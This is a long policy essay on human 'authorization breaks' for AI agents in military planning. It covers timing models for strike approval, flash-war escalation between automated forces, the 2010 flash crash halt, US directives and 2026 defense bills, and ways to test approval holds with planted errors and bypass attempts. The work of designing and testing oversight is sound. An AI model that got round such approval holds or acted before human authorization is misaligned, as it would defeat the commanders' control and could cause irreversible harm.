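The effect of a short pause depends on how much time a force has to spare. If a launcher needs 12 minutes to fire and drive away, a force that takes 15 minutes to find and hit it will be too late even without a pause. A force that takes 10 minutes could pause for one minute and still hit the launcher, but if it paused for three, the launcher would be gone.

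When AI speeds up the rest of a planning cycle, human approval takes up a larger share of it. Suppose a cycle takes 60 minutes, including 10 for approval. If AI cuts the other 50 minutes to five, the whole cycle is four times as fast, but approval has gone from a sixth of it to two-thirds. Approval is then the obvious place to look for more speed, even though the colonel who approves the plan takes no longer than before.

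### When a review adds no delay

A 20-minute review doesn't necessarily delay a strike by 20 minutes. Mechanics have to load weapons, crews need a briefing, and tankers have to get into position. If this work continues while the colonel reviews the order, then

added delay = max(0, R − S)

where R is the review time and S is the slack, meaning the time that the remaining preparation would take anyway. R includes any time the order spends in the colonel's queue.

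| Aircraft available | Preparation left | Review | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground, without weapons | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | None |
| On alert, armed and fueled | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Already overhead | None | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

If the headquarters has only five minutes to prepare a strike that will arrive before the launcher leaves, it has to use the aircraft on alert. The review adds 15 minutes, so the launcher will be gone before the strike arrives.

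Preparing for a strike that nobody has approved has drawbacks too. It ties up aircraft, an opponent may notice it, and the colonel may find it harder to refuse once the engines are running. An earlier break is also more likely to delay the strike, because the staff don't know what to prepare until the commander chooses between jamming and striking. If he takes ten minutes, the strike may be ten minutes later. The staff could prepare for both, but they would then be readying aircraft they might not need.

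The test of whether review is worth its cost can now include the chance of losing the target. Suppose launchers leave at random, after an hour on average. An extra 15 minutes then loses about 22 percent of them (1 − e^(−15/60)). Take the earlier illustrative figures, with the reviewer who catches half of the wrong proposals, but count the cost of delay as lost targets. Review then prevents 10 units of harm per proposal, at these costs:

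| Benefit of a correct strike | Cost if review adds no delay | Cost if review adds 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 200 units, such as saving a crowded base | 9.8 | 51 |

For the ordinary target, review is worth the delay. For the launcher that threatens a base, review causes about as much loss as it prevents if it fits inside the preparation time, and five times as much if it doesn't. The law may still require a person to decide. The headquarters should concentrate on making reviews faster for urgent targets, for example by keeping a second drone or a patrol nearby, because minutes saved elsewhere may gain nothing.

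### Three days to plan a day of flying

Most operational planning is much slower than a strike on a launcher. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), describes the 72-hour cycle in which American staffs plan each day's air missions, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War.

| Hours before the flying day starts | Work |
|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | The staff turn the commander's guidance into a directive |
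| 60 to 36 | They develop and rank the targets |
| 48 to 18 | They match targets with weapons, aircraft and crews, and schedule the missions |
| 18 to 12 | They write and send the air tasking order, with details such as call signs, refueling and radio frequencies |
| 12 to 0 | Units have the order and can get ready |

This schedule has plenty of room for an authorization break. An officer could spend two hours on the final order while units got ready, without delaying any flights. Even if everyone else stopped work for two hours over the target list and two more over the order, the pauses would take less than 6 percent of the cycle.

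Most of the delay that frustrates commanders comes from the planning itself. Staff keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and have to reconcile copies held at different commands. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two researchers saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit a couple of dozen targets that had become urgent. The staff knew about these targets, but the list is locked 36 hours ahead, and each late addition means changing aircraft, tankers and schedules throughout the plan. Unexpected targets can go through a faster process, but only a few aircraft are on alert for it.

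A slow process can still be careless. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that someone might move a target to the no-strike list while another command continues to work from an old copy. After three days of planning, that command would then strike a target that somebody had already ruled out. Software that kept one current list would make the process faster and safer.

They expect AI to draft a schedule in minutes, which would cut that step from 12 to 18 hours to a few hours, including review. Writing the order would take only as long as people needed to check and approve it. In a similar example about ammunition supply, they suggest that planners could use the time saved to respond faster or to review plans more thoroughly. But they also warn that leaders may underestimate how long judgment takes and press staff to shorten it. If the 72-hour cycle shrank to 12 hours, the same four hours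 of review would take up a third of it, and a commander who wanted an eight-hour cycle would be tempted to remove the review.

### When no review fits

A missile that flies 300 meters a second and first appears on a ship's radar 3 kilometers away will arrive in ten seconds. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships use as a last defense, has to track the missile, aim and destroy it in that time. A five-second pause would use up half of it. The five-second proposal therefore exempts such systems. Phalanx and the Aegis and Patriot air defense systems have for decades been able to engage targets without a person firing each shot.

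People still make a decision in these cases, but earlier, when they switch on the automatic mode. An authorization break can go at that point, before the gun goes live. An officer could confirm that an attack is likely, that friendly aircraft know to stay away, and that the gun's limits on range and direction make sense. The F/A-18 shootdown shows why that officer must also know exactly what the switch will do.

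The exemption from the pause should cover only the defense itself. Shooting down a rocket can't wait for a colonel's approval, but attacking the launcher that fired it often can. Combining the two in one automatic response would exempt the counterattack from review along with the defense.

Computer networks raise the same problem. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) describe cyber defense systems that choose their response to an anomaly within milliseconds. Older automation carried out a response that someone had approved in advance, whereas an agent picks from several permitted responses based on context. Whoever preauthorizes the agent therefore has to accept any of those responses, so they shouldn't include actions such as disconnecting a military hospital.

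### The case for speed

A fair assessment of a pause counts the people who die during it as well as those it saves, though advocates of pauses tend to focus on the latter. If an enemy battery causes two casualties every four minutes, delaying the strike on it by 12 minutes for a review results in six more casualties, who should count as much as the civilians a mistaken strike would kill.

An opponent who knows about the pause can also plan around it. If reviews take 20 minutes, the enemy can move launchers every 15 minutes, or park forty decoys in view to fill the colonel's queue. Oktenli wants systems to stop before high-stakes actions, but he writes in his Modern War Institute essay that slowing autonomy to human speed "concedes the tempo advantage" to an adversary who won't slow down.

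Jamming is an even bigger problem for a weapon that needs permission. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a weapon that can't reach its controllers may be useless without it. But the group argues that nobody can recall the weapon then either, so a mistake is more likely and harder to stop.

According to Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs*, a person who teams up with a computer to play chess adds no value with only 30 to 60 seconds per move. By analogy, a 45-second approval could slow the strike without improving the decision. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because a chess computer can see the whole board, while the colonel may know something that the agents don't. But if she has only their map and 45 seconds, the comparison is probably about right.

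### Delay only where it matters

Oktenli answers the case for speed with what he calls "strategic latency", which means deliberately keeping a delay to protect human judgment. This is most practical when a force delays only the steps it can't undo. Agents could combine sensor data, discard poor options and move supplies at full speed, then wait before the strike. Paul Scharre, quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, says it may often be possible to keep a person in the loop "without sacrificing much in the way of a time delay", because the person only has to authorize the target, not steer the weapon.

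To see when this holds, suppose a traditional staff takes 90 minutes to turn a report into a strike order, and agents take one minute. The colonel then reviews the agents' order for 20 minutes, while the opponent uses similar agents and skips the review.

| | Aircraft need 30 minutes to prepare | Aircraft already overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional staff, with review | 120 minutes | 110 minutes |
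| Agents, with review | 31 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Agents, without review | 31 minutes | 1 minute |

Strategic latency works well for most planned strikes, because when the aircraft need preparation, the headquarters can keep the review and still get the full benefit of the agents. It works poorly for fleeting targets, because when the aircraft are already overhead, the opponent is 20 minutes faster wherever the break is placed.

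### Two automated forces

A force that gives up its pauses to keep pace with an opponent also risks escalating a confrontation before its commanders can intervene. Two navies on either side of a strait might each have software authorized to take small defensive steps by itself. One side's drone drifts off course, and the other side's software turns on a targeting radar. The first side's software treats the radar as preparation for an attack and jams it. The second side, now partly blind, sends armed drones forward. Every step is within limits that somebody approved, but the whole exchange could take less than a minute, and an attack would already appear to be developing when the admirals first looked at their screens.

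CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarizes the arguments about "flash wars", in which the speed of autonomous weapons causes unintended escalation. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania adds that commanders under time pressure may increasingly defer to the machine's judgment. If so, having people present on both sides might not stop the escalation.

An authorization break on one side can interrupt an escalating exchange, even if the opponent never pauses. For example, if there has already been jamming and an officer has to approve sending armed drones forward, the exchange stops there until she decides. A break only before the first shot would come too late, because by then both sides would believe they were under attack.

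*AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for the Singapore institute RSIS, offers a way to identify which earlier steps should wait. Phua observes that leaders often act on a warning before they understand it, and that a sensible precaution can look like preparation for an attack. Before responding, they should therefore consider whether the other side will see the response, whether they can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to drop, and whether it limits their later options. In the fictional headquarters, the tankers' flight inland may need its own break during a tense peace because the other side can see it. Once the war has started, the enemy already expects attacks, so a limit on the combined moves may be enough.

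Phua describes two false alarms in which people had time to think. In 1983, Soviet warning systems indicated a possible missile attack, and in 1995, Russian leaders had to judge whether a rocket launched from Norway was a threat. Neither warning led to a counterattack. These cases support leaving time for reassessment, although, as Phua notes, they don't show that AI will cause similar crises.

Nobody has yet observed a flash war between states. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) points out that the dangers of AI might instead make leaders more careful about where they use it, and that the evidence either way is "nascent".

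### What wargames can add

With no real cases to study, researchers have used wargames. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a report for the research organization RAND, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) concluded that the speed of machine decisions could lead to inadvertent escalation, and recommended wargaming more scenarios at the operational and strategic levels. A wargame can reveal a route to war that planners hadn't considered, but it can't establish how likely that route is, because it has few players and they may take risks that real leaders wouldn't, knowing that nobody will die.

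Other RAND researchers designed a closer comparison of human and machine control. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game. One experiment introduced remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, and another gave vehicles an AI system that improved battlefield awareness. The fights involved company-sized units, which have far fewer decisions to coordinate than a headquarters. A remotely operated vehicle also needs a person to control it throughout, not just to approve its shots. The design is therefore better suited to studying vehicles than authorization breaks.

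In the US Army War College game where a team adopted Donovan's flawed plan, the organizers had discouraged the team from using AI at the start, and the players asked for a plan as soon as they could. They got one immediately but took half an hour of play to notice its flaw. Wilcox and Metcalf had no matched team that paused to check the plan first, so the game can't measure what a pause would have gained. It does show how a force can move quickly through the early part of the decision cycle and lose the time later.

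A better test would give several teams the same agents and the same opponent, and require some teams, chosen at random, to take a break before irreversible actions. The organizers would plant errors in some proposals and make some targets leave early. They could then count wrong strikes, missed targets and losses together to see whether the teams with breaks did better overall.

### The five-second halt of May 6, 2010

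The flash crash of May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, is a measured case of automated systems reacting to one another until something stopped them. Staff from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), two US regulators, investigated it. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their final findings to September 30, and *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post, reproduces the official executive summary.

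The crash began in E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices were already falling because of worries about European debt when a mutual fund started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund had set its software to target sales of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

That rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell extremely quickly, bought some of the contracts and then traded them among themselves. This raised trading volume, so the fund's software sold faster, even though few other buyers remained.

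| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's software starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software halts E-Mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. Prices steady and soon start to recover |
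| 2:45 to about 3:00 | Many individual stocks collapse, then recover |

At the worst moment, the price fell too fast for any person to step in. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME Group, which owns the exchange, said that the price had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second. According to a company letter published by the SEC, the last six points took five milliseconds, as the falling price set off automatic orders to sell. The exchange could stop the fall only because it had decided in advance what would trigger a halt.

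The halt was a structured delay, not an authorization break, since trading restarted after five seconds without anyone's approval. It helped by giving the market time to change. According to the official account, selling pressure eased and buying interest grew.

The timing is good evidence that the halt helped, but it isn't proof. CME Group testified that the E-Mini stopped falling at the halt while the stock market, which lacked this mechanism, kept falling steeply. The company was defending its own product, and nobody can know what prices would have done without the halt. Still, the fund's software kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose, so the recovery didn't require the fund to stop selling.

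Pauses also contributed to the second part of the crash. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after sharp price moves so that staff could assess the risks. Gregg Berman, an SEC official, said in a speech that traders couldn't tell whether the prices were real or the result of faulty data. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes months of interviews with them. Some firms withdrew, while others traded by hand but could follow only some of their usual stocks because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

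With so many buyers gone, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Each firm's pause may have been prudent, but together the pauses made the market worse. Berman compares them to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, which he calls "a mess". The SEC then approved a trial rule that paused trading in a stock across exchanges if its price moved 10 percent in five minutes. Some later pauses are longer than the original halt. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-minute pause if S&P 500 futures move more than 3.5 percent within an hour overnight.

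All E-Mini trades went through one exchange, so its operator could stop everyone at once, and nobody could keep trading E-Minis while a rival was halted. No operator can pause two opposing armies this way, so if one side's software pauses for five seconds, the other side gets five seconds to act unopposed. A strike that has hit its target also can't be undone, whereas the exchanges canceled over 20,000 of the most distorted trades after the market closed.

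The market evidence therefore supports fast automatic halts inside one force, where a commander does control all the agents. If two of the force's systems start reacting to each other, a halt could stop both before anyone understands the cause. The halt should then last until an officer approves a restart, because an automatic restart could set off the same exchange again.

### Could rivals pause together?

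A pause that both sides observed would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting. For example, two rivals could agree that after any collision or exchange of fire, their automated systems would suspend all attacks for 30 minutes while officers talked over a direct line. Defense against incoming missiles would continue.

Even without an agreement, a pause can be in a state's own interest. Let q be the chance that an alarm is false, W the loss from attacking because of a false alarm, and L the extra loss from waiting when the alarm is real. Waiting is better if

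q·W > (1 − q)·L

If waiting when the alarm is real would do as much harm as attacking on a false alarm, a state should wait only when the alarm is more likely to be false than real. If waiting would do a tenth as much harm, it should wait whenever the chance of a false alarm is above about 9 percent.

This fits Horowitz's view that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack can be expected to be less likely to integrate AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. Their L is smaller because an opponent can't disarm them while they wait. A state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has a much stronger reason to automate, and it is also the state that rivals would most like to see pause.

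SIPRI (2025), a Swedish research institute, reports that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. These statements don't commit them to a pause of any length, and don't cover the conventional fighting that could lead to such a decision.

Checking compliance would be the hardest part. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* raises the objection that if nobody can verify how capable a rival's AI is, there may be little reason to expect other restraints to hold. Removing an authorization break is even easier to hide than a powerful model, because a state could show inspectors software that waits for approval and then drop the requirement with an update that night.

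Rivals would do better to agree on conduct they can see. Satellites and radar can show whether aircraft stayed behind a line for 30 minutes, whatever software was controlling them. Response times would also reveal some violations. If a system repeatedly fires within a tenth of a second of a new event, no person reviewed the decision. A slow response is much weaker evidence of human review, since software can wait 20 minutes without anyone looking at the order.

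Logs could help after an incident. Each side could regularly send the other a short code computed from its approval records, without revealing the records. In a dispute, a trusted third party could examine the records and check that they still produced the same code. This would expose later changes to the records, but not actions a state had left out from the start or approvals an officer had given without reading the order.

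States are most tempted to secretly break an agreement to pause when a few minutes of surprise could decide a war, so reciprocal pauses are more realistic for incidents at sea or in the air than for an attack on a rival's missile forces. The two sides could start with short pauses in places where both can observe the result, and each could keep the right to resume if the other acts during the pause.

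## What the rules require and how to test a break

A state can hardly promise a rival that its software will wait for approval if its own rules don't require this. American rules require an order from the president before nuclear weapons can be used. For other operations, no published US rule requires planning software to hold each consequential action until an officer approves it. Rules of engagement, many of them secret, may require particular approvals in particular wars.

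### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate levels". A design can meet the requirement by making judgment possible, even if an officer doesn't exercise it before a given strike.

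It also permits autonomous weapons, which by definition can select and engage targets without further human input once someone has activated them. A semi-autonomous weapon may find targets, rank them and time the shot, but it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator's selection is close to an authorization break for each target, or for a specific group of targets such as one formation of tanks.

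Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that policy alone puts some weapons in the semi-autonomous category. For example, the directive counts some homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely the missile will detect only the chosen target. No mechanism makes the missile wait if a bus drives into its view.

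The directive's strictest mandatory pause applies to whole types of weapon. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it. A substantial change to its algorithms or targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

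For individual attacks, the rule closest to a break applies when a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended. The weapon must then end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. A drone sent to search one valley for 30 minutes could attack without further input during that time, but would have to stop or get operator input once the time ran out.

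The directive also requires displays that clearly show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. The Patriot officer who accidentally fired a missile in 2003 by ordering the launchers to get ready needed such a display.

### Whether planning software is covered

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, and systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore does not cover most of what the agents do in the fictional headquarters.

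| Agent's action | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| Ranks a strike above jamming | No. Software that ranks options is not a weapon system |
| Sends fuel trucks to an airfield | No. The trucks are unarmed |
| Moves tankers and a surveillance aircraft inland | No, if the aircraft are unarmed |
| Sends a strike order to a squadron with human crews | Probably not to the agent, though it may apply to the weapons the crews carry |
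| Sends a target straight to an armed drone, which attacks it | Probably yes, because the agent and the drone together select and engage the target |

The last two answers are interpretations. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's general dictionary, so lawyers would have to decide whether the planning software is part of the weapon. Officials reviewing a new autonomous weapon must also consider the planning process around it, but software that isn't connected to such a weapon gets no review under the directive.

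Lawmakers seem to read the directive the same way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defense bill would require the Pentagon to revise the directive to cover mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

People who use planning software still have a law-of-war duty to verify targets, but that duty doesn't require a particular mechanism in the software.

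### The overdue revision

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also calls for a yearly review. The update was still pending when Tan wrote in July, and no new version appears to have been published by early December.

The memorandum suggests what a new version might emphasize. It calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A system that acts first and lets people correct it afterwards could meet that definition. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable for the lawful use of AI, but it doesn't require them to approve particular actions.

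NSPM-11 also rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. That guidance included a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. NSPM-11's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but it orders a classified annex, which may contain a similar prohibition.

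### Nuclear launch and existing law

The defense act for fiscal 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The act leaves the mechanism to the codes and two-person teams already in use.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a political commitment with no inspections or penalties, and it didn't define control. A president with three minutes to respond to a computer's warning would meet its terms, even if software supplied all the information and options.

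The defense act for fiscal 2026 is broader. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it calls for a Pentagon strategy on advanced AI that includes guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making". The strategy could include authorization breaks, but the act's wording doesn't require them.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Congress came closer to detailed rules in June 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defense bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that most of the language on AI came from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee also used parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

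| Provision in the committee's text | What it would provide | Would it hold an action for approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | Someone who watches the system | No |
| Methods of intervention or termination | An emergency stop | No |
| Fail-safe mechanisms for manual control | A way for people to take over | No |
| Records of the data and logic behind target selection | Evidence for investigators | No |
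| A ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | A human decision | Yes, in effect, for that decision |

The committee uses "fail-safe" to mean a weaker protection than Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults". The committee's version lets a person take control, which helps only if the person realizes something is wrong.

The records could help settle disputes like the one over AI's role in the Minab strike. The text would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. The nuclear ban would not stop AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Under the ban alone, the president could decide on a launch from a list of options that software had already narrowed.

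Press accounts made the provisions sound stricter than they are. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly's amendment would block the elimination of human involvement in the kill chain. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the limit, which forbids lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The amendment wouldn't require approval of each strike, since the Pentagon's directive uses much the same phrase and permits autonomous weapons. Liang says the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of such weapons. Putting the directive's standard into law would still prevent the Pentagon from removing it by rewriting its own policy.

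The bill then stalled in the Senate. The committee had approved it 18 to 9, but LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a motion to move toward debate failed on July 14, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, because such motions normally need 60. The House passed its own version on July 22. House committee members had written a less detailed text on AI that, in Liang's account, gave more deference to the Pentagon.

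On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text based on its own version and the House's. The House copy from that day, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), left the bill number blank. Both chambers have to pass the same text and send it to the president before it can become law.

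It isn't yet clear whether the June provisions survived, because the committee's announcement doesn't list what the negotiators kept. The first two titles of the compromise, on procurement and research, include sections on autonomy in uncrewed vessels and on data security for AI systems. None of their section headings mentions human judgment over the use of force or nuclear launch, but those provisions could be in a later title. For now, the June provisions are proposals and don't bind the Pentagon.

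### A duty to be able to stop, and a duty to wait

Most of these rules require that people be able to stop a system, while an authorization break requires the system to wait for a person's approval. If everyone in the headquarters fell asleep, agents with a working stop button could send forty strike orders without violating most of these rules, but an authorization break would require them to hold all forty.

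An inspector would also test the two duties differently, pressing a stop button to check that people can stop the system and leaving the system alone to check that it waits for approval. A headquarters needs both, since waiting for approval doesn't help once an approved action starts to go wrong.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include some AI used in hiring, education and policing. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding or reversing their output and interrupting them with a "stop" button or similar control. Companies must also enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias.

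One paragraph of Article 14 goes further and requires an authorization break with a two-person rule. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone most of them.

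None of this covers the fictional headquarters, because the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If a company sold the same face recognition system to an army and a police force, the Act could apply to the police's use of it but not to the army's.

A rule also has to change what people build. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by a congressional watchdog. Officials told the watchdog that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines. Someone therefore has to measure whether a break works, whatever rule requires it.

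### Testing the hold

The simplest test is to submit a harmless order and leave the approval request unanswered. The release program should let the order lapse. Testers should then try to send the order with an expired approval and with someone else's approval, and to send it by radio, chat and the older planning program.

A hold that passes every test may still fail in use. Fatmi's prototype passed all 200 of its timeout and off-switch trials, but even if those were random samples of real use, the failure rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the figure would cover only the kinds of attempts the testers made, and an attacker would look for one they had missed.

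### Time and rejections

The release program can easily record how long each approval takes, but an average can hide very fast approvals. If the colonel approves nine orders in 5 seconds each and spends 10 minutes on the tenth, her average is over a minute. The headquarters should look at all the times and compare each one with the length of the order. At an ordinary reading speed, a 500-word order takes about two minutes, so an officer who approves it after 20 seconds hasn't read all of it.

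Long review times are harder to interpret. The order may have been open on the colonel's screen while she was on the telephone. Under a rule like the proposed five-second minimum, she could also wait for the button to light up and then press it without thinking. Review times are therefore better evidence that a review was too short than that it was careful.

The share of proposals that reviewers reject can mislead even more. This share is

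r = p·d + (1 − p)·f

where p is again the chance that a proposal is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one, and f the chance that she rejects a good one. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Good proposals rejected | 10 of 980 | 28 of 980 |
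| Share of all proposals rejected | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Two reviewers can have identical rejection rates even if one catches nearly every error and the other catches none. A low rate may mean that the proposals are good or that nobody is checking them, while a high rate may be due to careful reviewers, poor agents, or an officer who dislikes the software. Setting a target for rejections would make the rate even less useful, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting unimportant orders.

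A change in the rejection rate is more informative than the rate itself. If the colonel rejects 6 percent of orders in the first hour of a shift and 1 percent in the eighth, and the mix of orders is the same, she is probably tired.

### Errors planted in the queue

To measure d directly, testers have to know which proposals are wrong. They can plant some errors themselves, as Anthropic did when it showed its testers a dangerous command. Similarly, airport software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

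For strikes, the release program must mark each planted order so that it can't go out even if the colonel approves it. She must not be able to see the mark, and it shouldn't depend on the agents. Running the test on a copy of the system would be safer still, although reviewers may be more alert when they know it is a test.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If she catches 5 of 10 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 19 to 81 percent. If she catches 50 of 100, the range is about 40 to 60 percent. Even a reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still miss up to 14 percent of such errors.

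A headquarters that reviews 200 orders a day and plants four more would need 25 days to reach 100 planted orders. Planting them faster would change the share of errors reviewers find, which is what the headquarters is trying to measure, because people tend to find a larger share when errors are common. The planted orders also take up review time, so the headquarters should count them toward each reviewer's limit.

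The choice of errors matters at least as much as their number. Reviewers might catch every misspelled place name and still approve a strike on a school that used to be part of a military base. Testers should copy the mistakes behind real accidents, such as an outdated target record, a missing identification code, or a man confused with a militant who has the same name. Testers should also vary the errors, because reviewers will learn to recognize repeated ones.

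Testers should introduce some errors well before the colonel's screen. For example, they can put an outdated record into a copy of the target database and see whether anyone catches it at any stage. If no one does, the colonel may not be at fault. When every source she can consult repeats the error, the problem is with her information.

### Lapses and overrides

Lapsed orders show where the hold is preventing action, but the total doesn't show why they lapsed. Suppose 30 of 100 orders lapse. If reviewers never opened 25 of them, the headquarters probably has too few reviewers or too many proposals. If instead the targets had moved in 25 cases, the deadlines prevented strikes on the wrong places. The release program should record whether anyone opened each order and whether the facts behind it had changed.

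A very low share of lapses can be a warning too, since it may mean officers approve orders quickly to beat the deadline. Repeated submissions also distort the count. If an agent submits the same target six times and nobody answers until the sixth, the log will show five lapses for one delayed decision.

The number of emergency overrides should be compared with the number of emergencies. Four overrides in a month sounds low next to 2,000 orders, but it is high if the communications links failed only once. An officer who wasn't involved should review each override and judge whether there was a real emergency.

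If staff never override the break, it may suit their work, or they may have found a way around it. Comparing the squadron's strike records with the release program's permits would help to tell which. For example, if the squadron flew 212 strikes and the program issued permits for 205, the other seven strikes need to be explained.

### A simulated crisis

A break that works on a quiet day may fail when orders arrive four times as fast. To test for this, a headquarters could replay a busy day at increasing speed, plant errors throughout, cut one communications link, and have a senior commander keep asking why the strikes are late. Testers would look for the point where reviewers start missing more errors.

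The results need careful reading. In this invented example, two headquarters each have one reviewer and receive 40 orders an hour.

| | First headquarters | Second headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per order | 90 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Orders that lapse | None | 70% |
| Reviewed orders rejected | 4% | 4% |
| Planted errors caught, among those reviewed | 15% | 75% |

With the earlier illustrative figures, in which a correct strike brings 20 units of benefit, the second headquarters gains about 169 units an hour and the first about 74, leaving aside losses from delaying approved strikes. The first still appears to cope better, because it answers every order while the second lets most lapse.

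The ranking reverses if each correct strike is worth 200 units, for example because it protects a crowded base. The first headquarters then gains about 6,900 units an hour and the second about 2,200. A commander therefore has to decide how bad it is to miss a target before choosing which result to aim for. The second headquarters can also avoid the choice by adding reviewers.

Exercises can mislead in either direction. As in wargames, officers may take more risks than they would in a real war, or they may check more carefully because evaluators are watching. A four-hour exercise also can't reproduce conditions in the sixth week of a war. Running some exercises without warning, and at the end of a normal shift, would help with both problems.

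### From "appropriate" to a number

With these measures, a headquarters could turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" into a pass-or-fail requirement. For strikes, it might require reviewers to catch at least 70 percent of planted errors while orders arrive at 40 an hour for four hours, and require every order to have a current approval before it leaves. The 70 percent is an example, and a commander would have to justify the real figure by the harm that missed errors could do.

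Reviewers would have to catch about 79 of 100 planted errors to show with reasonable confidence that their true catch rate is above 70 percent. If they examine 20 in each exercise, that takes five exercises. The headquarters should also limit lapses, or reviewers could pass by examining only a few orders very slowly. It should set both figures before the test so that the results can't influence the choice.

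The people who run the test shouldn't belong to the unit that wants the system or the company that sells it. The Senate committee's text would have the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing check that autonomous and AI systems work in realistic conditions. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
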